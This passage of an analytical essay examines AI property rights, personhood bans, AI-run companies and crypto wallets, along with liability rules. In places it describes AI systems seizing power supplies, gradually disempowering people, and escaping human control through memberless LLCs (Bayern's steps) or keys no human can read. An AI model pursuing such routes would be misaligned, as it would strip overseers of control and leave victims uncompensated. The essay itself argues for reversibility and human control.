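But an AI can copy itself, so its scarce resource is more likely to be chips or energy than time. If chips are scarce, it can hire people, who don't need chips to live. If energy is scarce, people and the AI compete for it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Even when trade remains possible, it doesn't guarantee people a living wage. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but most horses' work no longer covered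 the cost of their feed.

The arithmetic is also too favourable to peace because it ignores discounting, the preference for a gain now over the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, which is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. The total passes 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. Peace therefore requires trade to be very frequent, or very valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

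The model also counts only the 5,000 for a player who attacks late, leaving out its earlier profits. An AI that had traded for 20 years would presumably still have its savings, and might have spent some of them on improving its chances in a conflict. Only the value of future trade would then deter it from attacking.

The evidence from human affairs is encouraging but indirect. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the two groups in each case had roughly equal abilities, and neither could copy its members or expect to do without the other's work.

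### How an AI could accumulate capital

Human fortunes tend to shrink because people spend money and divide what is left among their children when they die. An AI would have to pay for chips and electricity, but it could reinvest nearly everything else indefinitely. It could also copy itself. The copies would have to share its money, but each could work, so a skill that made money in one market could soon make money in hundreds.

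Suppose AI systems own 1% of the world's wealth and people own the rest. Both earn 7% a year after inflation. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 3% a year. This example leaves out taxes, transfers between the two groups and any fall in returns as capital grows.

| Years | AI wealth | Human wealth | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
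| 50 | 29 | 434 | 6% |
| 100 | 868 | 1,903 | 31% |
| 121 | 3,593 | 3,540 | 50% |

AI systems would therefore need more than a century to acquire half of all wealth through thrift alone. If they also invested better and earned 15% a year, they would need 42 years.

Real fortunes rarely grow this smoothly. In 1797 the London merchant Peter Thellusson left about £600,000 to accumulate during the lifetimes of descendants who were already alive. This alarmed Parliament, which restricted such arrangements in 1800. By the time his heirs received the money in the late 1850s, lawsuits and poor management had consumed most of the expected growth. An AI might manage its money better, but it would still face taxes, competitors and bad investments.

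Companies can also last for centuries and reinvest their profits. But their shareholders can demand dividends or sell the business, and an AI that owned itself would have no shareholders.

AI systems' growing wealth would also change the terms of peace. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any peaceful split that gives it more than that. If AI systems use their wealth to raise their chance of winning to 90%, they can expect 72% from fighting, and people can expect 8%. Peace can still be better for both sides, but AI systems would prefer it only if they had at least 72% of all resources. Property rights could therefore prevent a war and still lead to gradual human disempowerment.

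A ban on AI ownership would not stop wealth from concentrating. *How to Count AIs* points out that the returns from automating human labour will go somewhere. Nor would a ban keep human owners in charge. *The Silent Consensus* argues that competition gives them a reason to take their "hands off the wheel". But under a ban, a person would still hold legal title and could sell the company, spend the money or leave it to an heir.

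### Hoel and Aguirre's case against personhood

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against giving AI either natural personhood, which human beings have, or juristic personhood, which companies have. Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires consciousness. They don't rule out artificial consciousness, but they think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They add that even a conscious system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, and that this problem is worse because the leading systems increasingly work as swarms. Swarms also complicate ownership, because if a thousand copies of a model share a task, it isn't obvious which of them owns the payment.

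They object that company-like rights, too, would lead to human disempowerment, and they want the law to avoid a slippery slope towards further rights. They also recommend that AI be non-conscious, that natural persons stay in control, and that the law require registration and readable decisions. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, predicts that individuals, companies and AI systems themselves will soon press for legal personhood.

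*Human Indignity* (2018) describes one such slippery slope. An AI first gains legal personhood through a company. Legislatures then grant AI agents equal rights in the name of equal treatment. As AI systems become dominant, they give themselves special rights and reduce people's rights.

The history of companies only partly supports the idea that AI systems could own property without gaining political power. Companies have owned property for centuries without gaining a vote in national elections. Salib and Goldstein add that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections. In 2010, however, companies gained political influence without a legislature having to decide that they deserved it, when the US Supreme Court ruled that they may spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising.

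Property rights can also be hard to take back. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so a European country that made an AI system a legal person might have to justify taking its assets. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something frightening. That is plausible after a failed attack, but less so if AI systems have been quietly accumulating property for 40 years and many voters work for them or owe them money.

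The claim that owning property would lead to full human rights for AI systems is speculative. The claim that they could turn wealth into political influence is more credible, because they would need no new rights to do so. An AI whose only right was to own property could still hire lobbyists, buy newspapers and lend money to governments.

### Limited and supervised property rights

Salib and Goldstein think that rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy would make people less safe, and they would attach duties to the rights they support. An AI might have to record how it used its computing power, and the law could forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence. Penalties would reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a broader approach, under which AI agents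 would receive the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves.

These duties would address much of the worry about AI systems accumulating wealth, but only if regulators could enforce them against a system that might be cleverer than they are. A limit on an AI's wealth would have to cover all its copies together, like the spending limits for purchasing agents.

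The corporate form proposed in *How to Count AIs* has a human owner, who has little reason to let the AI spend the company's money on private goals the owner doesn't share. This limits how much the AI itself can accumulate, but it also removes most of the incentive in Salib and Goldstein's game, because the AI no longer keeps what it earns.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that even if some future AI systems became natural persons under US law, the government could still require an off-switch that suspended a system and stored its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. They take no position on whether such systems should be built. A suspended system might still own shares, so a court would also need the power to freeze its assets. Otherwise, other AI systems could continue to manage them on its behalf.

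A trust might give both sides more of what they want. A human trustee would own the assets and have to spend them on the AI's permitted goals, for example by buying computing time for mathematical research. An independent person could sue the trustee for failing to do so. The trust could ban political spending and require the trustee to spend all income within a set period, such as five years, so that little capital builds up.

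A trust would be a weaker promise than ownership because a legislature could abolish it more easily. Salib and Goldstein want a commitment that people can't easily withdraw, since an AI that expects to lose its rights has less reason to cooperate. Hoel and Aguirre fear losing control, which is a reason to prefer an arrangement that people can reverse. No law can fully meet both aims. For now the case for reversibility is stronger, since nobody has shown that a promise about property would make any current AI system behave better.

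## Drafting a ban on AI ownership

A legislature that decides against AI ownership could leave the law unchanged, since AI systems aren't legal persons and so can't own anything. But a statute can prevent judges from recognising an AI system as a person before legislators do. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, consider this the main effect of the American bans so far. A statute can also specify who owns whatever an AI agent earns.

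Some sponsors mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Representative Cody Maynard gives the example of a self-driving car company that blames a crash on the technology. Courts can already usually trace responsibility to a person or company, so this part of a ban adds the least to existing law.

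### Ohio's House Bill 469

In September 2025, Representative Thad Claggett introduced one of the most detailed proposals, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs from data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic or other computational methods. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University told legislators that this definition would include spellcheck and GPS navigation, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Claggett promised to tighten the definition.

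The bill then declares AI systems non-sentient and denies them any form of personhood. An ownership ban doesn't need the declaration about sentience, because companies own property without being sentient. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that such laws treat an unsettled scientific question as settled, and suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. An expiry date would suit a declaration about sentience much better than a rule about assets, because ownership of the assets would become uncertain when the rule lapsed.

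Under the bill, an AI system can't marry or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any such marriage or appointment is void. The bill doesn't specify what happens to a contract that an AI "manager" signed before anyone objected.

The property clause bars the law from treating an AI system as an entity that can own, control or hold title to property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. The clause mentions control but deals only with legal recognition, so an agent that has the password to a bank account can still move the money.

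The bill attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. Suppose a pension company uses software to manage $10 million of its customers' savings. Read literally, the clause attributes the savings to the company, because it operates the software. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafter could prevent the dispute by limiting the clause to assets that have no other legal owner.

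H.B. 469 holds the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects. But the bill defines "owner" to include anyone who creates an AI system, so a developer could fall under both rules. The bill also defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, as *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) points out.

TechNet, a trade group that includes leading AI firms, argues that existing product liability law covers defective design. Scott disagrees, saying those laws generally apply to tangible goods, not software. If he is right, the bill would create a new liability for developers. He wants an exemption for open-source developers.

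The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. Claggett, who chairs the committee, said in November 2026 that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December, so at the start of December the bill seemed likely to lapse when the two-year session ended.

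### The laws that states have enacted

In September 2026, Alexander and Caviola counted four states that had enacted bans on AI personhood. None of the four laws expressly bars AI systems from owning property or assigns their earnings to anyone.

| State | What the law does | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | Denies personhood to AI | Indirect, because only a person can hold title |
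| North Dakota (2023) | Defines "person" for the state's code, leaving AI out | Indirect, through statutes that use the word |
| Utah (2024) | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Indirect, but the definition of personhood includes a person's legal rights |
| Tennessee (2026) | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from "person" in the state's code | Indirect, through statutes that use the word |

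Idaho's two-sentence law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and preserves it for existing companies and municipalities (reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status*, 2023).

The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) is more precise about whom it binds. The ban applies to courts, the state legislature, local councils and other public bodies that decide cases or make rules, according to the definition in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026). A future legislature could still repeal it. The ban doesn't apply to private companies, so a business that opened an account in an AI system's name would not violate it.

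Utah defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person. Since ownership is one of those rights, a Utah court would probably have to reject an AI system's claim to a house. But a lawyer could argue that one right doesn't amount to personhood. North Dakota's original bill addressed that argument by also banning "any right personhood entails". The bill would have denied personhood to corporations too.

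North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) treats only Idaho's and Utah's laws as true bans, because North Dakota's only defines a word. Tennessee's law, which took effect as a public act on 28 April 2026 according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), could be described the same way. A definition controls how judges read statutes, but much of property law comes from earlier court decisions. A drafter who wants to bind judges should address them directly, as Utah does.

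Utah's law also faces a court challenge. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

The early laws may lack rules on earnings because AI was not their main target, and the animals and trees they also covered were unlikely to run businesses. Idaho's sponsor warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then considered bills that copied Utah's list of eleven non-persons, which includes weather and astronomical objects.

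### Bills in Missouri, Oklahoma and Kentucky

Missouri's *HB 1746* follows Ohio's approach. It would bar AI systems from owning property or holding company office, and would attribute their assets to the person or organisation responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. The bill was not among the four laws enacted by September 2026.

A Missouri Senate committee heard testimony on a similar bill in March 2026. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* reports the Missouri Chamber of Commerce's objection that unclear definitions could invite lawsuits against businesses that develop AI tools and deter them from investing in the state. This is a fair objection to the bill's liability and safety rules, since a company needs to know whether they cover its product. It is weaker against the ownership ban, because a company loses nothing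 if an unclear definition prevents its software from owning property.

Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Maynard may revive some of his AI proposals (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). Both proposals focus on legal status and blame, and neither appears to settle who owns an AI agent's earnings.

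### The Thaler cases

Copyright and patent law show what can happen when nobody names a human creator. In 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied to register copyright in an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his "Creativity Machine" as the author and claimed the copyright himself as the machine's owner.

The US Copyright Office refused to register the image. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the appeals court held that he had raised this too late. Under the ruling, the image has no copyright, so anyone may copy it.

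Thaler also failed to get American and British patents for a food container and an emergency beacon that he said another of his systems, DABUS, had invented. American courts held that an inventor must be a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Later that year, the UK Supreme Court held the same under British law. It also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS. A farmer who owns a cow generally owns its calf, but the judges declined to extend that kind of rule from physical things to inventions.

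In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to produce the invention. A person who contributes enough to something made with AI can still be its author or inventor.

Ohio's attribution clause would not have saved Thaler's copyright claim, because there was no copyright to attribute and a state can't create one where none exists under federal law. The same limit applies in Arkansas, where a law in force since August 2025 gives ownership of AI-generated content to the person who provides the input, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). Unlike Ohio's clause, though, the Arkansas law is at least meant to identify a single claimant.

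An image without an owner does little harm because any number of people can use it at once, but ownerless money is a bigger problem because whoever reaches it first can spend it.

### Who owns $50,000 earned by an agent

Suppose one firm builds an AI agent, a second hosts it, and a user runs it to translate technical manuals. Customers contract with the user, and the agent earns $50,000.

The four enacted laws establish only that the agent doesn't own the money. Ordinary contract law probably gives the money to the user, who then pays the other two firms whatever she agreed to.

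Ohio's bill makes this less clear. The builder is responsible for development, the user for operation, and the host could claim to be responsible for deployment or operation. Each could demand the whole $50,000. A court could split it into three shares of about $16,667, but the bill refers to "the person" responsible and has no rule for sharing. The user would probably win, but without the bill she would not have needed a lawsuit.

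Suppose the agent mistranslates a voltage and a customer's machine burns out, causing $80,000 in damage. Ohio's liability clause makes the user responsible because she employed the agent. If she keeps the agent's earnings, they cover all but $30,000 of the damage. If a court attributes the earnings to the builder, she must pay the full $80,000 without them. This split is possible because the bill uses different tests for assets and liability.

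The user might also have given a false name and disappeared. The builder and host would then have good reason to deny responsibility, because whoever accepts the $50,000 would also face an $80,000 claim. Ohio's bill has no rule for assets that nobody claims. American states can take custody of bank accounts whose owners have been out of contact for several years, but an agent that keeps taking orders and paying its hosting bill could make the account look active.

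Even an undisputed owner may not control the money. If only the agent has the password, a judgment in the owner's favour doesn't get her into the account. Alexander and Caviola suggest that a ban on AI access to bank accounts would address the accumulation of wealth better than a ban on personhood. Such a ban would deal with control directly but also stop an agent from paying the owner's electricity bill. A drafter could instead require the owner to keep control over the account.

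A clause that dealt with these problems could read:

1. No court or public body may recognise an AI system as the owner of property or the holder of any other right of a person.
2. This law does not change the ownership of an asset that already has a legal owner.
3. Any other asset that an AI agent obtains belongs to the person who directed the agent when it obtained the asset. An "AI agent" is software that can choose and carry out transactions without a person's approval.
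4. A person who owns an asset under paragraph 3 is liable for harm the agent caused in obtaining it, and may not give up the asset to avoid that liability.
5. Anyone who lets an AI agent manage their assets must be able to withdraw them and end the agent's access at any time.
6. If nobody can identify the owner within a year of a public notice, the state must hold the asset. It must first compensate people the agent harmed, then keep the rest for anyone who later proves a claim.

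Ordinarily, the user keeps the $50,000 under paragraph 2 because her contracts already make it hers. Existing liability law would still determine what she owes for the machine. If she has disappeared and nobody can identify her, the state takes the $50,000 and pays it to the customer. The customer is still $30,000 short, but could try to recover that from the builder if a defect in the agent caused the mistranslation.

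The clause doesn't give unclaimed money to the host, even though the host may be the easiest party to find. Giving it the money would reward it for failing to check who its customers were. Paragraph 3 could cause disputes when one agent hires another, so a fuller version should trace the instructions back to the person who directed the first agent.

Paragraph 5 gives the owner the power to intervene, but it can't make her use it. She could keep the password and still leave every decision to the agent, whether she holds the assets directly or through a company.

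## Companies and crypto wallets run by AI agents

An AI agent can control assets in at least two ways even if the law bans it from owning them. A company can hold legal title to the assets while the agent makes the company's decisions, or the agent can hold the key to a crypto wallet that belongs to someone else.

### Companies without human members

American law makes it fairly easy to put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called members, normally lose only what they put in if the company fails. They can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement. In a 2014 essay, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that this freedom could leave a company with no human owner at all. For an AI agent, the steps would be:

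1. A programmer forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the agent decides and continues to exist even if it has no members.
3. She transfers $100,000 to the company and gives the agent access to its accounts.
4. She resigns as a member.

The company still owns the $100,000 and can still make contracts, but nobody owns the company. The agent can use the company's legal rights even though it has none of its own.

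Bayern's argument depends on the company surviving the programmer's resignation. A uniform act that many states have adopted normally dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. The act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. Bayern pointed out that the 90-day rule wasn't on the list and concluded that a member could cancel the rule in advance.

A court might refuse to enforce the operating agreement of an LLC with no members, since an operating agreement is an agreement among members. Nobody would be left to receive the profits or to sue if the agent wasted the money. Bayern also described a variant in which two LLCs become each other's only member before the programmer leaves both. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. A judge could well treat this as a sham, but somebody would first have to bring a case, and no court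 appears to have ruled on either version.

In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and warned about its consequences. He expected such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, because prison doesn't deter software. The software could also trade under the company's identity without revealing that no human was in control. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) says of money laundering that a human has so far always been responsible for the abuse of a shell company, but that AI may change this.

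LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this. Most of them don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can quickly move its registration elsewhere. Places that compete for registration fees also have little reason to ask difficult questions. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* puts Delaware's income from company fees at nearly $2 billion a year, about a third of its budget.

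His prediction about crime is more speculative. A criminal can already hide behind a false name or a paid stand-in, which is simpler than building a company without members. The more likely problem is a company whose legal owner is a human who leaves everything to the agent.

Wyoming has explicitly allowed software to manage a company. Its 2021 law covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run a shared business through programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions maintained by many computers. Under the original law, a DAO could register as an "algorithmically managed" LLC, managed by its program instead of its members. The program had to be updatable, so that a company couldn't get stuck with a faulty one. According to MIT, legislators later debated how to ensure meaningful human control of these companies. One difficulty was how the state would find out if no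 human remained in control. Amendments in 2022 seem to have narrowed the option by giving management to the members, either alone or together with the program.

### Control by private key

A bank checks who its customers are, and a court can order it to freeze an account. Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin have no equivalent institution. Each wallet has a private key, a secret number that produces digital signatures. The computers that maintain the blockchain accept a payment if the signature is valid and the wallet contains enough money, without checking who signed. Anyone who has the key can therefore move the money, and no one else can.

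Suppose a woman lets an agent trade with $50,000 in a crypto wallet. If both have the key, either can empty the wallet. If only the agent has it, she can't recover the money even with a court judgment. Switching the agent off might destroy the key, and then no one could move the money.

Developers have tried to build agents whose keys no human can read. In October 2024, a team from the companies Nous Research and Flashbots set up an agent whose key was generated inside a protected part of a processor, which was meant to hide the key even from the team.

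A wallet that requires two of three keys to make a payment avoids much of the danger. The agent could have one key, the owner another and a law firm the third. The agent could propose a payment but not complete it alone. If the agent failed, the owner and the firm could recover the money. For small purchases, the owner could give the agent a separate wallet containing $500.

Commercial services tend to keep a human account holder. According to SiliconANGLE, customers of the crypto exchange Coinbase can connect an agent to their existing account and set spending limits. The agent can trade from a separate portfolio or from the main balance. The separate portfolio is safer, since a user who forgets to set a limit can lose only what she put there. TNW's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* questions whether limits chosen by the user are enough when the agent makes the decisions.

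Some blockchain programs have no key that would let anyone change or stop them. In 2024, a US federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction programs of this kind used by Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The judges reasoned that the programs weren't property because nobody could own or control them. A law that covers only "property" controlled by AI might therefore miss such programs, so drafters may need to regulate the people who create or use them instead.

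### Who formed Manfred's company

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company, Aineko LLC, which is registered in Ohio. According to JBizNews, ClawBank claimed that nobody had directly instructed Manfred to do so. ClawBank also reported that Manfred had a federal tax number, an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, claimed in its blog post *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) that no human signed the founding documents.

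That claim is hard to reconcile with the rules. *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) of the Ohio Revised Code requires "one or more persons" to sign the articles that create an LLC, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. Another company could sign, but then somebody would have had to act for that company.

The tax number raises the same difficulty. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires an applicant to name a responsible party, a person who controls the entity and manages its funds. That person must have a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number, and a stand-in with little or no control doesn't qualify. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* adds that an individual with authority to bind the entity must sign the form. Banks must also identify and verify anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of a company that opens an account, according to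 *Business Banking Account for an LLC* by Meow, a company that offers accounts to AI agents.

The reports by JBizNews and BlockEden.xyz don't name Aineko's signatory, responsible party or owner. Ohio doesn't require a company's articles to list its members, so the filing might not reveal the owner either. ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, or another person probably filled these roles. BlockEden.xyz concedes that otherwise the IRS would regard the tax form as inaccurate. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes Conder's claim that the agent "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation. Even if the agent did all the paperwork, the company may still have a human owner.

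In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes how Claude filed his company's Delaware papers and applied for its tax number, but he had to give an identity-checking service his Social Security number, driving licence and a selfie. By default, Meow's agents can't move money on their own, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. But an owner who passes the identity check and then loosens that restriction could leave the agent to run the company.

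### Delaware's draft bill

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2 June 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a separate legal form for companies run by AI agents. A single member would own the AIC, the AIC would own the assets, and an AI agent would manage them.

The bill blocks Bayern's method. An AIC that loses its only member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change this. One AIC also can't be the member of another. Membership ends automatically if the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt. The last member's legal representative may then wind up the business but doesn't have to, and the AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time. A court can appoint a receiver, but only if someone notices the problem and asks for one.

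The member can be an ordinary Delaware company, and the bill doesn't require a human to ultimately own the AIC. An AIC must give its registered agent, the local firm that receives legal papers for it, the name of a human who represents the member, but the bill doesn't require that person to supervise the AI agent.

The agent runs the business and must record every action it takes. It can pay profits to the member if enough capital remains. The member can retrain the agent or dissolve the company. If the AIC has no agent, the member must appoint one within 30 days and manage the business in the meantime. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. However, a *Fortune* article by two of the plan's leading supporters describes an AIC that sues "at the agent's direction" (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

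**The capital test.** An AIC is adequately capitalised only if it meets five conditions:

- it can continue as a going concern
- it has enough capital for its type of business
- it can pay its debts as they fall due
- its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount
- it has at least that minimum amount in cash or safe, short-term investments.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum. If that minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $300,000 in assets and $150,000 in debts would pass the fourth condition. But if only $60,000 of the assets were cash, it would fail the fifth, and the member would have to add $40,000 in cash.

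A member whose AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred isn't liable merely because the AIC acted as the member's agent or instrument. This protection doesn't apply if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. Other law can still make the member liable for its own conduct, such as careless training of the AI agent.

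The bill contradicts itself about large claims. Suppose an AIC with $300,000 in cash and no debts burns down a warehouse worth $2 million. The bill requires the member to add enough capital to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. With a minimum of $100,000, the member would have to add a little more than $1.8 million, and the warehouse's owner could enforce that duty as a creditor. But another section protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". If the duty to add capital prevails, the member has almost no limited liability, whereas if the protection prevails, the warehouse's owner gets $300,000. The drafters should specify which section prevails.

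**Knowledge and intent.** The bill presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. If an agent sells pumps after receiving a safety recall, a buyer doesn't have to prove what the software understood. Gervais and Nay recommend much the same approach to courts. But these presumptions don't establish what the member knew, so a victim who wants to reach the member's money would need separate evidence.

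AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can suspend some of its usual rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each test within it could last at most 24. Only entities organised in Delaware could apply. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the chief justice would decide on applications. AICs could deal only with other organisations, not consumers, but their mistakes could still hurt bystanders.

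An applicant must swear that it can terminate its agent when the trial ends or the state suspends it. The application must also describe the applicant's emergency measures, but the bill doesn't require the applicant to demonstrate them. The bill also doesn't require the member to hold the keys to the AIC's crypto wallets. An applicant could therefore stop the agent as promised and still leave funds in the wallets that nobody can reach, including the AIC's creditors. A better rule would require the applicant to shut down a test version and recover its funds before the AIC begins trading.

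### The dispute over Delaware's plan

John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail. In their view, a legal form makes an agent's conduct traceable and gives the people it harms a specific entity to sue. They warn that these companies will otherwise move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

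The argument about having a target is weak, because courts can usually already trace an agent's acts to the person or company behind it. The offshore argument is more plausible, but the companies most willing to accept a supervised trial are probably not the ones most likely to hide abroad. The best reason for the trial may be that regulators would learn how such companies behave while there are few of them.

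Critics mostly object to the liability protection. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" (TechRadar, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). Christopher Bruner, another law professor, sees no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause (WHYY News, *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*). State representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the protection would encourage the use of riskier models (*Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Hoel and Aguirre's case against company-like rights for AI would apply here too.

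The criticism is only partly right. Anyone can already run an AI agent through an ordinary LLC, usually without a duty to keep the company funded, so the AIC is stricter in that respect. But a court can sometimes hold an LLC's owner liable for treating the company as a mere instrument. The bill removes that possibility when the AIC has enough capital, but nobody has set the minimum that largely determines how much is enough.

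State representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the bill, told Delaware Public Media that the subcommittee spent a lot of time on protecting the public. She said that a lawyer would review the agent's logs, but the June text does not require this. Some accounts also describe financial services as excluded, but the text excludes only banking, so an AIC could trade shares or cryptocurrency if other laws allowed it.

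On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware Governor Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He asked for all the state's documents on the proposal by 9 November and drew attention to the role of Nay's company, Norm Ai. Delaware had paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media.

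Meyer first questioned the timing, five days before an election, and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Comer's party loses control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), so the inquiry may not continue. The objections could outlast it, since Burns is a Democrat. Delaware's AI Commission still had questions about the bill in late October and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. WHYY News expected lawmakers to consider it in 2027.

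### Splitting a business into many companies

A capital requirement for each company offers little protection if one owner can own a hundred companies. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents an economic analysis of this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, posted in November 2026. Zucca starts from the fact that AI entities cost almost nothing to create.

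A company with 100 units of capital that causes a loss of 50 can pay the victim in full. If its owner had first divided the business among 100 companies with one unit each, the company responsible could pay only 1, and the owner would keep the other 99. With 20 companies of 5 units each, the victim would still get only a tenth of the claim.

Companies already market this kind of division. Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a separate company for each agent, partly to contain liability, and advertises setup in 15 minutes. Delaware's sandbox would discourage doing this on a large scale, because the committee must approve each test and every AIC pays $1,000 a year in tax. But the bill doesn't limit how many AICs one member may own.

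Shared defects can make a common fund too small. Suppose each of the 100 companies has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 50 in a year. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a year, and a fund of 250 will almost always be enough. If all the companies use the same model, they may instead have a 1% chance of all failing together. The average yearly loss is still 50, but a joint failure costs 5,000, and the fund can pay only 5% of that.

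Ordinary capital rules can fail to cover such a failure. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, so a shared failure with a 0.4% chance each year is too rare to count. Yet if that failure caused a loss of 5,000 units, it would cost an average of 20 a year. A safety measure that prevented it for 5 a year would save society an average of 15 a year. But the owners can lose only their 100 units, an average loss of 0.4 a year, so they have no financial reason to pay for the measure.

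Zucca concludes that the model's developer has the decisive influence over shared defects but bears little of the harm. He compares this to securitisation, where a lender sells bundles of loans to investors but normally has to keep at least 5% of the risk. If the 100 companies pay 100 of the 5,000 and the developer pays 5% of the rest, the developer pays 245 and the victims bear 4,655. Zucca argues that the developer would have to bear nearly all of what the deployers can't pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear all the harm its defects cause.

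The analysis is theoretical, and it matters most if many agents fail together, which is plausible given the evidence that language models share errors. Full liability could also discourage developers from releasing useful models, and courts would have to decide whether the harm came from a defect in the model or from the deployer's instructions.

### Remedies against shell companies

For the same 100 companies with one unit of capital each, the main remedies would produce these payments:

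| Remedy | Paid when one company causes a loss of 50 | Paid when a shared defect causes a loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
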